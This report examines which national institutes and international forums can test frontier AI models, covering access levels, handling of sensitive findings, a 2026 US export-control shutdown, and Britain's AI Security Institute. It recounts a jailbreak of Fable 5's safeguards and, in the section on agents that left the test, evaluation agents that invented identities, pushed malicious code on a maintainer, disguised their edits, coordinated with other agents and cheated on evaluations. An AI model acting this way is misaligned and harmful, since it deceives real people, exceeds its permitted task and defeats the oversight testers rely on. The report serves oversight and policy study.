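# Which international forums can test frontier AI models, keep secrets and act in time

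## What a forum needs in order to assess a frontier model

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A model that can draft a contract may also help someone break into a computer network or work with a pathogen, so governments want to know what each new model can do. They disagree about whether models should be examined in national institutes that run their own tests, in groups such as the G7, or in United Nations bodies open to every state. That choice largely determines who can examine the model and who learns the results.

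On 7 April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find unknown flaws in software and write working attacks that exploited them. It had already found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic said it was keeping the model from general release because of this jump in capabilities. It shared the model with selected organisations instead, so that they could repair their software before attackers had anything similar. The programme's announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), lists twelve launch organisations, including Anthropic, and mentions more than 40 others without naming them.

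Anthropic largely decided who was entitled to know what, and anyone it did not inform directly had to rely on blog posts. Software maintainers heard about flaws in their own code. The US National Security Agency was among the unnamed users, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and its British counterparts had access through Britain's AI Security Institute. A second Axios *Scoop* (2026), two days later, reported that the agency responsible for defending American civilian infrastructure against cyberattack had received a briefing but not the model. *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* (Schaefer, 2026) reported that the European Union was still asking for access in May.

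After several weeks of work with its partners and the US government, Anthropic then added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to the programme. According to *Expanding Project Glasswing*, they had to meet the company's security requirements to get access. In October the company moved the programme's members into a larger scheme with three tiers of access for security professionals.

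### Evaluations and findings

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes two kinds. In "capture-the-flag" challenges, the model has to break into a target system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on the expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. The second kind is an attack on a simulated company network, which takes 32 steps from first reconnaissance to full control and would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

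A dangerous-capability finding is an evaluation result showing that a model could materially help cause serious harm. Turning a score into a finding takes judgement. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own once someone had given it access. It declined to draw a stronger conclusion because its simulated network had no active defenders and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute had also capped each attempt at 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), and performance was still improving at the cap.

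The model at first failed to solve a second simulated network, built around industrial equipment. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported that the institute had seen Mythos Preview solve both networks. A finding therefore depends on the test's date and budget, and a government that receives only the headline result cannot judge how far to rely on it.

### Levels of access

How much a tester can establish about a model depends on what the developer provides. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts the types of access by depth, and the table below draws mostly on it.

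| Level of access | What the tester can do | What this can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Use the released product, with its filters and usage limits | What ordinary users can get from the model, though only after release |
| Pre-release interface | Send queries before the public can | The more obvious dangers, while the developer can still change or delay the release |
| Safeguards-off version | Query a copy with refusals and filters reduced or removed | Whether the model is unable to do a task or only refuses it |
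| Fine-tuning | Train the model further on the tester's own examples | A firmer upper limit on what a determined user could bring out |
| Internal reasoning and logs | Read the model's unedited working and the developer's own test records | Why the model failed at a task, and whether the developer's reported results hold up |
| Weights | Examine and alter the trained parameters and the activity inside the model | Hidden abilities that questioning alone can miss |

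Access to a version without safeguards probably makes the largest single difference when testing for dangerous capabilities. A model that refuses to write an exploit scores zero on a test of exploit-writing, even if a user who defeats the refusal could get a working one. Developers frequently give American government testers versions without safeguards, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a May 2026 notice from NIST, the US standards agency. Companies also distinguish between versions with and without safeguards in their own assessments. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5, a successor to Mythos Preview, could significantly help well-resourced attackers with chemical and biological weapons if its safeguards were removed, although it placed the model below its own threshold for help with novel ones.

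Fine-tuning matters most where outsiders will be able to modify the model after release. This applies especially to open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. Every forum has the deepest level of access to these models from the day of release, but can get it earlier only if the developer agrees.

The rows are not strictly ordered by depth of access. Charnock and colleagues class seeing the model's reasoning as one of the shallower forms of access, and a company may well show it to a tester who cannot fine-tune the model. A tester may also get much less than the developer's records. OpenAI once assured the evaluation group METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results, which was useful, but METR had to take the company's word for it.

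Giving testers deeper access to a model exposes more of its developer's secrets. A tester who can see the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word may be able to work out its size and parts of its design, and one with a full view of its internal activity might reconstruct some of the parameters. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage this risk by keeping the weights on their own servers and letting testers work through a special interface or on the premises. Those arrangements protect the weights but do less to protect the results, which the tester has to take away if anyone else is to use them.

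### Three kinds of sensitive information

A developer's trade secrets include its model's design, training data, weights and release date. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues for far more outside scrutiny than companies now receive, but accepts that many details relevant to safety are legitimately confidential. A leak hurts the company, and it also hurts the tester, because a company that gives access voluntarily can withdraw it. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, a proposal for how the British and American institutes should deal with their foreign partners, lists the loss of companies' trust among the main risks of sharing information.

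Material that would help an attacker, such as exploits, laboratory protocols and ways around a model's safeguards, raises a different problem because the harm falls on third parties, whoever owns the document. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls such material an information hazard. It also notes that researchers who study AI assistance with weapons, or publish their findings, may inadvertently violate national security laws or the treaties on biological and chemical weapons. Researchers often test AI assistance with harmless tasks instead, such as making a pharmaceutical or growing low-risk bacteria, and infer how much it would help with weapons.

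The same report notes that relevant data are often classified, particularly data on states' own use of AI. Classified intelligence belongs to a state, so testers need clearance to check a model's answers against it, and even cleared testers may not be free to tell foreign colleagues the results.

One item can fall under several of these headings. The weights of a model like Mythos Preview, for example, are both a trade secret and a tool attackers could use. Thurnherr proposes sorting such cases by asking whether the information is proprietary and whether a leak could advance others' AI capabilities or damage national security. If the answer to both questions is no, the institutes should share by default. If the answer to either is clearly yes, they should withhold the information for now, perhaps with exceptions for trusted allies. Unclear cases should be decided individually. The second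 question puts material useful to attackers and state secrets in the same category. That can work for two allied governments deciding what to share, but it works less well for a body with many members, where a state may be willing to discuss a hazard but unable to reveal its intelligence about it.

Whether to share results also depends on timing. Thurnherr would withhold pre-release test results from the wider network of institutes until the model is released, and then consider sharing them case by case.

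### The parts of a finding

A forum does not need to receive all of a finding. The account in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Anthropic's technical report on the model (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), can be divided into four parts, each with its own risk.

The most basic finding is that a capability exists, for example that the model can turn a flaw in a browser into a working attack. Thurnherr warns that even leaked results like this can steer malicious or competing actors toward research they would not otherwise have thought promising. But such a finding does not reveal the method, and defenders who never hear of the capability cannot prepare for it.

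A forum also needs to know how strong the model is. Anthropic had earlier asked its previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, to write exploits for a set of flaws in the Firefox browser that have since been repaired. It produced two in several hundred attempts. Carlini and colleagues reran the experiment with Mythos Preview and got 181. A government can use such a comparison to judge whether it faces a modest improvement or something new. The comparison gives an attacker little practical help, though a competitor might find it valuable before the model is released.

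How the testers elicited the capability is more sensitive information. Anthropic's method was simple enough to publish. The researchers put a program and its source code in an isolated computing environment and used a prompt of about a paragraph to ask the model to find a security vulnerability. They pointed separate copies at different files, starting with those the model had rated most promising, and had a final copy check the reports. Other methods take more skill, and some may work on models that the public can already use. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) treats some research on assessing dangerous capabilities as an area of mutual interest, but adds that methods for eliciting more dangerous capabilities could be sensitive to share.

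The most hazardous information is the working exploit or, in biology, the protocol. Over 99% of the flaws were still unfixed when Anthropic published, so Carlini and colleagues withheld the details and printed hashes instead. A hash is a short digital fingerprint of a document from which nobody can practically reconstruct the text. Once the document is published, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that Anthropic held that exact document in April. The company promised to publish each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the software's developers.

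Biologists who publish on AI have to omit dangerous details rather than delay publishing them, because a protocol for making a pathogen stays dangerous, whereas a software exploit loses much of its danger once users install the patch. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for AI agents doing biological work, reports that models match or exceed experts on certain tasks but omits the prompt for its task on evading screening. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) gives aggregate results and leaves out operational detail.

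Outsiders cannot check a claim when the evidence for it is withheld, as Carlini and colleagues concede. A hash only partly solves this, because it can show that a document existed, but until publication nobody outside can tell whether the flaw it describes was serious. The security writer Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities and complained that Anthropic was asking people to trust it. Part of this dispute is about which capability is being measured. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* separates discovering flaws from exploiting them, and the Firefox comparison, the most striking of Anthropic's figures, concerns only exploitation.

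Someone other than the developer could read the withheld part. Brundage and colleagues recommend redacted summaries for the public and full reports for company boards, executives and, in some cases, regulators. Internationally, the question is which body could take the regulator's place.

### The forums and the four tests

A forum is any body in which governments examine or decide on AI risk. Safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced models, whatever their official names, and several work together in an international network. Clubs, such as the G7 and the OECD, choose their own members. Universal bodies admit any state that wants to join, and governments disagree about whether that openness prevents these bodies from receiving dangerous findings. Anthropic has suggested another option, an independent body that brings companies and governments together, for the large cybersecurity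 projects that Glasswing began.

The same four tests apply to every forum. The first is access, which covers whether a forum can obtain the model, what level of access it gets, and on what basis. A forum with a legal right to a version without safeguards is in a different position from one that receives the same version as a favour.

Technical capacity means people, test materials and computing power. The AI Security Institute had tracked cyber capabilities since 2023 and built its own simulated networks before it could judge Mythos Preview. Anthropic hired outside security professionals to confirm the flaws described in the model's reports. A forum without these resources can assess only the evidence that others choose to produce.

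To keep secrets, a forum must be able to hold each of the three kinds of sensitive information and control who sees it, including among its own members. Adding recipients raises the chance of a leak, but small groups leak too. *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) revealed that a draft announcement describing Mythos and its cyber risks sat in a publicly searchable data store in March. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) relayed reports that unauthorised users reached the model itself on the day of the announcement. Neither leak came through an international body.

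A forum's speed depends on how long testing takes and how long governments then need to act on the result. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most outside evaluations, but evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, had about a week. More time allows better tests, but Charnock and colleagues point out that a developer may alter the model during those 20 days, so that the tested version is no longer the one released to the public. Governments then have to decide before the next model is released. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and by 6 October it was offering Mythos 5.1 to security professionals.

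## American testing in classified settings and the June 2026 ban on foreign access

Most leading frontier developers are American, so the United States government can reach their models more easily than any other government. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office inside the Department of Commerce's NIST, does the testing. It signed its first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024, when it was still the US AI Safety Institute. It later renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's AI policy, and on 5 May 2026 it announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then, according to NIST, it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on leading models that were still unreleased.

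The agreements cover testing before release, assessment afterwards and other research. CAISI can test models with their safeguards off, and it can work in classified settings, where cleared staff can check a model's answers against intelligence. It also convenes the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), where national security experts from other agencies give it regular feedback. Evaluators from those agencies can join the tests, so CAISI, a small measurement office, can draw on knowledge of weapons and intelligence that it would struggle to build up itself.

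The US center for AI safety needs the help. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story. In April 2026 a new director lost the job within days, and the next one resigned after a few months. The office also stopped publishing reports on how particular models performed, and in August members of Congress began asking why. By November it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and two former officials said its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that politics will now bias its findings, while others think the White House connection could bring it more money and influence.

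CAISI still publishes some of its methods. In late November it asked for public comment on draft guidance, announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "SI", for super intelligence, is the administration's preferred term for AI, and "uplift" is the help a model gives someone attempting a task. But a foreign government now has to ask for CAISI's findings on a particular model.

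### What follows a bad result

The agreements are voluntary, and nothing in NIST's description of them, which refers to "voluntary product improvements", allows CAISI to stop a release. If a test reveals a problem, CAISI can tell the developer and other agencies, but the developer decides whether to fix it, delay the release or go ahead.

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, requires agencies to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government these models up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" for early access. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) called the order voluntary in form but noted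 how much institutional structure it created.

Ten days later the Department of Commerce used export control law to force a company to withdraw a model. Neither CAISI's agreements nor the new framework had relied on that law.

### From release to recall

Anthropic released two versions of a new model on 9 June. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a small number of Project Glasswing partners. Fable 5, the public version, had much stronger safeguards. Before the launch, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private testers and Anthropic's own teams spent thousands of hours in total trying to get round those safeguards. None of them found a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden tasks.

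Stanciuc's *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (2026) reported that on 10 June a well-known figure claimed on X to have defeated Fable's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had also found a way round them, using prompts that led Fable 5 to identify a number of software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. The government learned of Amazon's findings and, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), issued the directive as a result.

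The Commerce Department's letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June. It required Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign national, including its own employees, could use either model inside or outside the United States. The letter contained no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood the concern to be a jailbreak of Fable 5, for which officials had offered only verbal evidence. The order took effect at once, and Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

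Anthropic objected the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It argued that the technique had exposed a few minor flaws, all previously known, and that other public models could find them without any jailbreak. The company said that applying the same standard to every developer would essentially stop new frontier releases. It did not dispute that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but it wanted a statute with a transparent and fair procedure.

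The letter was not public until Bloomberg published it on 16 June. On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to have the directive set aside.

Lutnick's second letter, sent on 26 June, lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of trusted organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff. More than 100 companies and institutions regained access, a source told Reuters, whose story ran in the South China Morning Post under the title *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). Fable 5 remained unavailable. Mythos 5 came back first, despite having fewer safeguards, because the government knew who would be using it. On the same day, OpenAI said it was limiting its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request, apparently without being sent a letter.

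Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown. The date of Mythos 5's full return is less clear. Anthropic announced on 1 July that access to both models was back, but said in the same post that Mythos 5 had been restored only to a set of American organisations. The company was still coordinating with the government over access for the remaining Glasswing partners, including the foreign ones, and gave no date.

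Fable 5 came back with an additional filter that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also interrupted harmless programming work more often. Anthropic promised designated government partners earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, along with technical staff and significant computing power for testing.

### Whether using a model is an export

The June directive was an "is-informed" letter, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), Commerce's export control office, can use to tell an individual company privately that it needs a licence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds for the letter. A section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 permits interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets BIS require a licence when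 there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries of concern, such as China and Russia.

Commerce stretched both the regulation's scope and the meaning of "export". The regulation concerns particular countries, but the directive covered foreigners from every country, including close allies. It is also doubtful that someone who uses a model over the internet has received an export, since the user only exchanges text with the model and the weights stay on the company's servers. BIS said in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Congress has been considering a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would let BIS regulate such access. As Mayer Brown points out, the bill suggests that BIS did not already have that power.

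To cover foreigners living in the United States, Commerce relied on the "deemed export" rule, which treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil as exporting it to that person's home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that a conversation with a model releases anything in this sense. It draws a comparison with ordinary software, whose object code (the version a computer runs) is excluded from the deemed export rules even though a patient engineer can work back from it towards the source code. Commerce could reply that competitors can reproduce much of a model's ability by training their own models on large numbers of its answers, a practice called distillation, which Anthropic has accused foreign laboratories of using. But BIS has said that merely potential access to technology is not a release, and the critics seem to have the better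 argument under the existing rules. The question remained unresolved when the controls were lifted a week after the lawsuit.

### The security case and the replies

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, defended the directive before a House committee in July. Members asked about a press report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House. Kessler would not confirm it and said the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks of disseminating the model. S&P Global (2026) reported that he pointed to CAISI when members asked who had done the evaluation.

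The government had a reasonable case for acting quickly. Because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were the same model underneath, anyone who fully defeated Fable's safeguards would have had one of the most capable hacking tools in existence. A foreign intelligence service could have used it the same day. The government can reverse a mistaken shutdown but not an intrusion. Even Mayer Brown, which found the order's worldwide scope unprecedented, accepted that the fear of misuse by foreign military intelligence had some basis in the public record.

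Anthropic responded about the specific jailbreak, saying its researchers gave the exploit task from Amazon's report to eight other models and all eight produced the same demonstration. The eight included Claude Haiku 4.5, a much weaker model, and Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese company. If that is right, withholding Fable 5 from foreigners did nothing to keep this ability from China. Anthropic was defending its own product, and no independent group has published a comparable test of the technique. But in S&P Global's account of the hearing, Kessler offered no technical rebuttal.

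The company also says that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. This seems to conflict with Kessler's account, in which CAISI supplies the assessments. Both accounts could be true, since officials might judge even strong safeguards inadequate for such a capable model. Still, no fixed connection is apparent between the government's test results and its actions.

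Other critics objected to the procedure. BIS consults the State, Defense and Energy departments on licence applications, but Kessler said the bureau had not needed an interagency review for this letter. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that major policy now came in private letters to single companies instead of rules that apply to all. Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration at Commerce under George W. Bush, welcomed the resolution but saw "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking" in the episode, according to the blog of Paubox, an email security company.

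The same informality made the directive fast. Commerce stopped a public release within three days of launch, which it probably could not have done through the ordinary rule-making that the directive's critics prefer. CAISI's agreements are still voluntary, so a developer may decline to hand over a model before release, but since the letter it can no longer assume that the government will allow the release to continue. Kessler told the committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the path in the June executive order.

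### Rules since June

The administration went back to voluntary arrangements on September 29, when it presented another executive order and an industry accord. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, described both as part of a preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. Six companies signed the accord, which covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. A few days later Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence.

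On 9 October the force's leaders declared that AI companies must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and repair the harm. Anthropic had just told the government about several incidents. During testing, one of its models had submitted 20 visa applications through the State Department's public website. A model had also sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. The State Department processed none of the applications and said that nobody had hacked its systems. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) noted in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* that officials had not explained how they would enforce the duty or what the penalties would be. The officials' statement referred to a memorandum of understanding with the companies and cited no statute, so it is unclear what would happen to a company that failed to disclose an incident.

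The duty applies once something has gone wrong. It does not entitle CAISI to access a model before release, and it leaves foreign access as it was after the June dispute. Commerce issued a new export rule in November, but it concerns chips for overseas data centres, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026).

### Foreign testers under American law

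The June directive showed that a developer's consent may not be enough for forums outside the United States. American export law defines a "foreign person" as anyone who is not a US citizen, a permanent resident or a member of certain protected groups, such as refugees. Most staff of any international body would fall under that definition. It also covers foreign governments and their agencies and expressly names international organisations, according to the text reproduced by the trade-law site CustomsMobile.

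A UN body would gain little by hiring only American testers, because the organisation would still be a foreign person. Bringing foreign testers to a secure room in California would not help much either, because the June directive also applied inside the United States. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped to test Fable's safeguards before the launch, with Anthropic's agreement. From the evening of 12 June, the institute would have needed an American licence to keep using the model. The European Union's AI Office would also have needed one if it had obtained access.

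The problem would have been worse for a forum in the middle of an evaluation. BIS sends its letters to the company in confidence, so an international team might learn of the restriction only when it lost access. The legal critics argue that Commerce had no authority to impose the restriction. But a developer facing such an order is still likely to comply before contesting it, as Anthropic did, and the model may be out of date by the time a court rules.

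Washington could solve this by licensing an international testing body. The second letter showed that Commerce can exempt named organisations and their foreign employees. The forum would want the licence in place before it needed to test anything, and Washington could still withdraw it. Classified tests would require a further agreement, because an export licence does not give foreign staff a security clearance.

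A forum could also leave the testing to the Americans and ask CAISI for its findings, though export law may limit what CAISI can share. The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein has suggested that a model's individual outputs could count as controlled technology if they contain information needed to develop items that the government already regulates. If so, CAISI or a developer could probably tell a foreign body that a model had written a working exploit, but might need permission to hand over the exploit.

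Open-weight models are much less of a problem because the export regulations generally exempt software that is already widely available. An international body could download and test such a model without asking the US government. To test an American company's closed model, it would need arrangements with both the US government and the developer.

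## Britain's AI Security Institute and its dependence on voluntary access

Britain set up its AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2023 and was testing models before their release within a few months. AISI has far more money than CAISI and still publishes results on named models, so it is a reasonable guide to what this work takes. But it has no right to access the models it tests. In the autumn of 2026, a White House request interrupted its access to new American models for at least 17 days.

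### Money, staff and tools

AISI is a directorate of Britain's science and technology department, with a budget of roughly $80 million a year. Bloomberg has described it as the world's best-funded government-backed AI body, according to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*.

By May 2024 the institute had more than 30 technical researchers and had announced an office in San Francisco, close to the main American developers. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits it with bringing first-rate technical staff into government on salaries below those of private companies, and calls these staff its most critical asset. Its teams now work on hacking, biology and chemistry, persuasion, fraud, the strength of developers' safeguards, and how AI agents might evade human control.

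A new testing body could reuse some of what AISI has built. AISI gives away Inspect, its software for running evaluations, and several other national institutes already use it. In June 2026, AISI released more parts of the system its researchers use.

Computing power is harder to borrow. A tester who cannot afford long runs will tend to underestimate a model, as the capped attempts with Mythos Preview suggested. AISI has since found that the cap also affects how fast the most advanced models appear to improve. The institute has published a tool that saves some of the expense by ending a test once the estimate is precise enough.

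AISI's other advantage is the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of the intelligence agency GCHQ that advises British organisations on defending their networks. The NCSC knows how real attackers behave and what a well-defended network looks like. AISI has consulted it on a series of simulated networks, each meant to be harder than the one Mythos Preview completed in April.

### The Zero Energy test

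The hardest of these networks so far is Zero Energy, which imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the American security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design. The work took five months, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

AISI planted a chain of weaknesses in its earlier networks for the model to find, but Zero Energy has no planted route. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that the aim was to see whether a model could discover a way in that the designers had not put there. This makes the test more realistic but harder to build, since the designers need enough expertise to remove the easy routes themselves.

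*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) gives the most detailed press account of the range's design. The network has three separately administered groups of Windows computers and accounts, one each for corporate work, management and research. Its defences include encrypted or signed internal traffic, a dedicated computer for the most powerful administrative tasks, and software that monitors the machines for malicious activity. Each model started on a machine running Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with hacking tools. The model could reach the network but had no account on it. Its task was to take control of the research group by recovering the stored hash of the chief administrator's password. AISI told the models this objective and gave them no further help.

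AISI tested three OpenAI models, all with their cyber safeguards off.

| Model | Success in completed runs | Median time | Median cost of model use |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. At the median prices, the 23 successful runs would have cost less than $7,000 in total. The main expense was the five months of skilled work spent building the network, and a body that could afford the runs but lacked the people to build the network could not have carried out the evaluation.

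AISI says the two successful models formed hypotheses about the defended services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, which it had not seen models do in its earlier networks. Henry de Zoete, who runs the institute, wrote on X, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

The conditions favoured the models. No human or AI defender was watching for intruders. AISI had turned off some Windows protections that did not work well on simulated machines, including Credential Guard, which protects stored login details and might have made a password hash harder to steal. The systems also lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. AISI had misconfigured a router, which let the models disguise their traffic as coming from inside the network and reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines.

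That last error is probably the most important, because it removed a stage of the attack. Even so, the models started without an account and gained control of the research systems every time. Zero Energy is also smaller and tidier than a real company's network. It has no cloud services, careless employees or forgotten old machines, and the last two would usually help an attacker. AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human hacker, and it thinks the agent could do better with a person steering it or a larger budget.

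AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes a rapid advance in cyber capability since April. The institute considers the results consistent with OpenAI's judgement that both models reach the company's "Critical" level for cyber. A government body therefore reached much the same view as the developer, using a test the developer had not designed. Such independent assessment is a large part of what governments want from an institute like AISI.

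AISI tested the unreleased GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November. A single median run of the older GPT-6 Astra would have taken almost half of that time, so the institute must have had the test network ready before the model arrived. OpenAI launched the model a few days later, and the public results followed about two weeks after the launch. The NCSC responded with its own advice. In *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), the NCSC's Peter Haigh told organisations that the progress of frontier models changes the risks for all of them. Few forums work alongside an agency that can turn a test result into national guidance so quickly. However, customers were already using the model by then, though with its safeguards on.

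### Agents that left the test

Four months earlier, between 25 and 28 July 2026, AISI had lost control of one of its own tests. It made the incident public in August. The institute was comparing an old simulated network with a new one by running seven models on them, 122 times in all. It had switched off the developers' filters against misuse and left the agents connected to the internet so that they could download tools as a human attacker would.

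In 10 of the 122 runs, an agent used that connection to act against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 such actions. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. The institute had regained access to Mythos 5 after the June export ban.

In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities, and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, it edited its earlier messages to look harmless. It also left notes on the code-sharing site GitHub offering to cooperate with other agents on the same task, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no evidence of real harm, but it concedes that several cases came close to causing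 it.

AISI's security team noticed the behaviour on the morning of 28 July, when data began leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The institute stopped every run within an hour, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier. The monitoring that caught it was for general security and was not designed to follow the test.

AISI had given the agents internet access, so they did not break out of their test environment. No one had told them to deceive people. They were trying to finish a hard task, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could not succeed without going beyond the task's limits, though agents with correct instructions sometimes behaved the same way. AISI is unsure how far Mythos 5 understood that the people it was writing to were real.

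The institute already knew of such risks. In April it had reported that an agent inside one of its test environments had worked out the institute's name and inferred the identity of a human operator. On 21 July, four days before the incident began, it reported finding cheating in all its evaluations of cyber capability. But it still relied on a decision about internet access that it had made for weaker models, and it admits it did not revisit that decision quickly enough.

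AISI then paused its riskiest cyber evaluations. It resumed most of its work around 1 October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Staff must now justify internet access for a test instead of granting it by default. The institute monitors risky evaluations while they run and can stop an action that goes beyond the task. Task designers also check that each task has a legitimate solution and assume that a capable agent may look for an illegitimate one. The NCSC helped with these changes.

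The incident is discouraging for a less experienced body. A new testing centre might copy AISI's networks and software but have no security team able to recognise odd traffic and shut everything down within the hour. It might then learn of such an attack from the victim. If the centre were international, the victim could be a citizen or company of a member state, and the members would want to know who had approved the test. AISI could answer to one government and call on one national cyber agency. Before its first risky test, an international centre would need to settle whom it answers to, which cyber agency it can call on and who may order a halt.

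The pause lasted about nine weeks, during which OpenAI and Anthropic both released new models. A centre without AISI's staff or the NCSC's support would probably have taken longer to resume.

### The September access dispute

While AISI was repairing its laboratory, it lost access to new models for a different reason. In September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the institute for testing. Anthropic announced that it was limiting the model to a set of American organisations and working with the US government to add other partners, including international ones, as quickly as possible.

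On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until American agencies had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates cyber policy for the president. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026), it was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to AISI.

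A senior American official told Politico that the aim was to make sure US systems were secure before the models went to partners. The official added that the developers were American companies and that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model". The security reason makes sense, because if a model can find flaws in widely used software, a government will want to fix its own systems before anyone else, even an ally, sees the model. The claim about past policy is harder to reconcile with the fact that AISI helped to test Fable 5 before its launch in June. Either American agencies had always gone first without anyone saying so, or the policy was newer than the official implied.

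The British government's public response was restrained. An official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, and de Zoete acknowledged that AISI had not had access to Anthropic's model. Privately, Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, lobbied the Trump administration to change its position. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that it had. *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times, said that American developers could again give AISI early access without coming into conflict with the administration.

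The two press reports are seventeen days apart, but the interruption lasted longer because Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1 before Politico published its story. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, writes that the White House "ordered" the companies to stop sharing, whereas Stan and Reuters describe a request. The difference hardly mattered to AISI. In June the Commerce Department had to impose an export licence requirement to cut off foreigners, but in September Anthropic seems to have complied without one.

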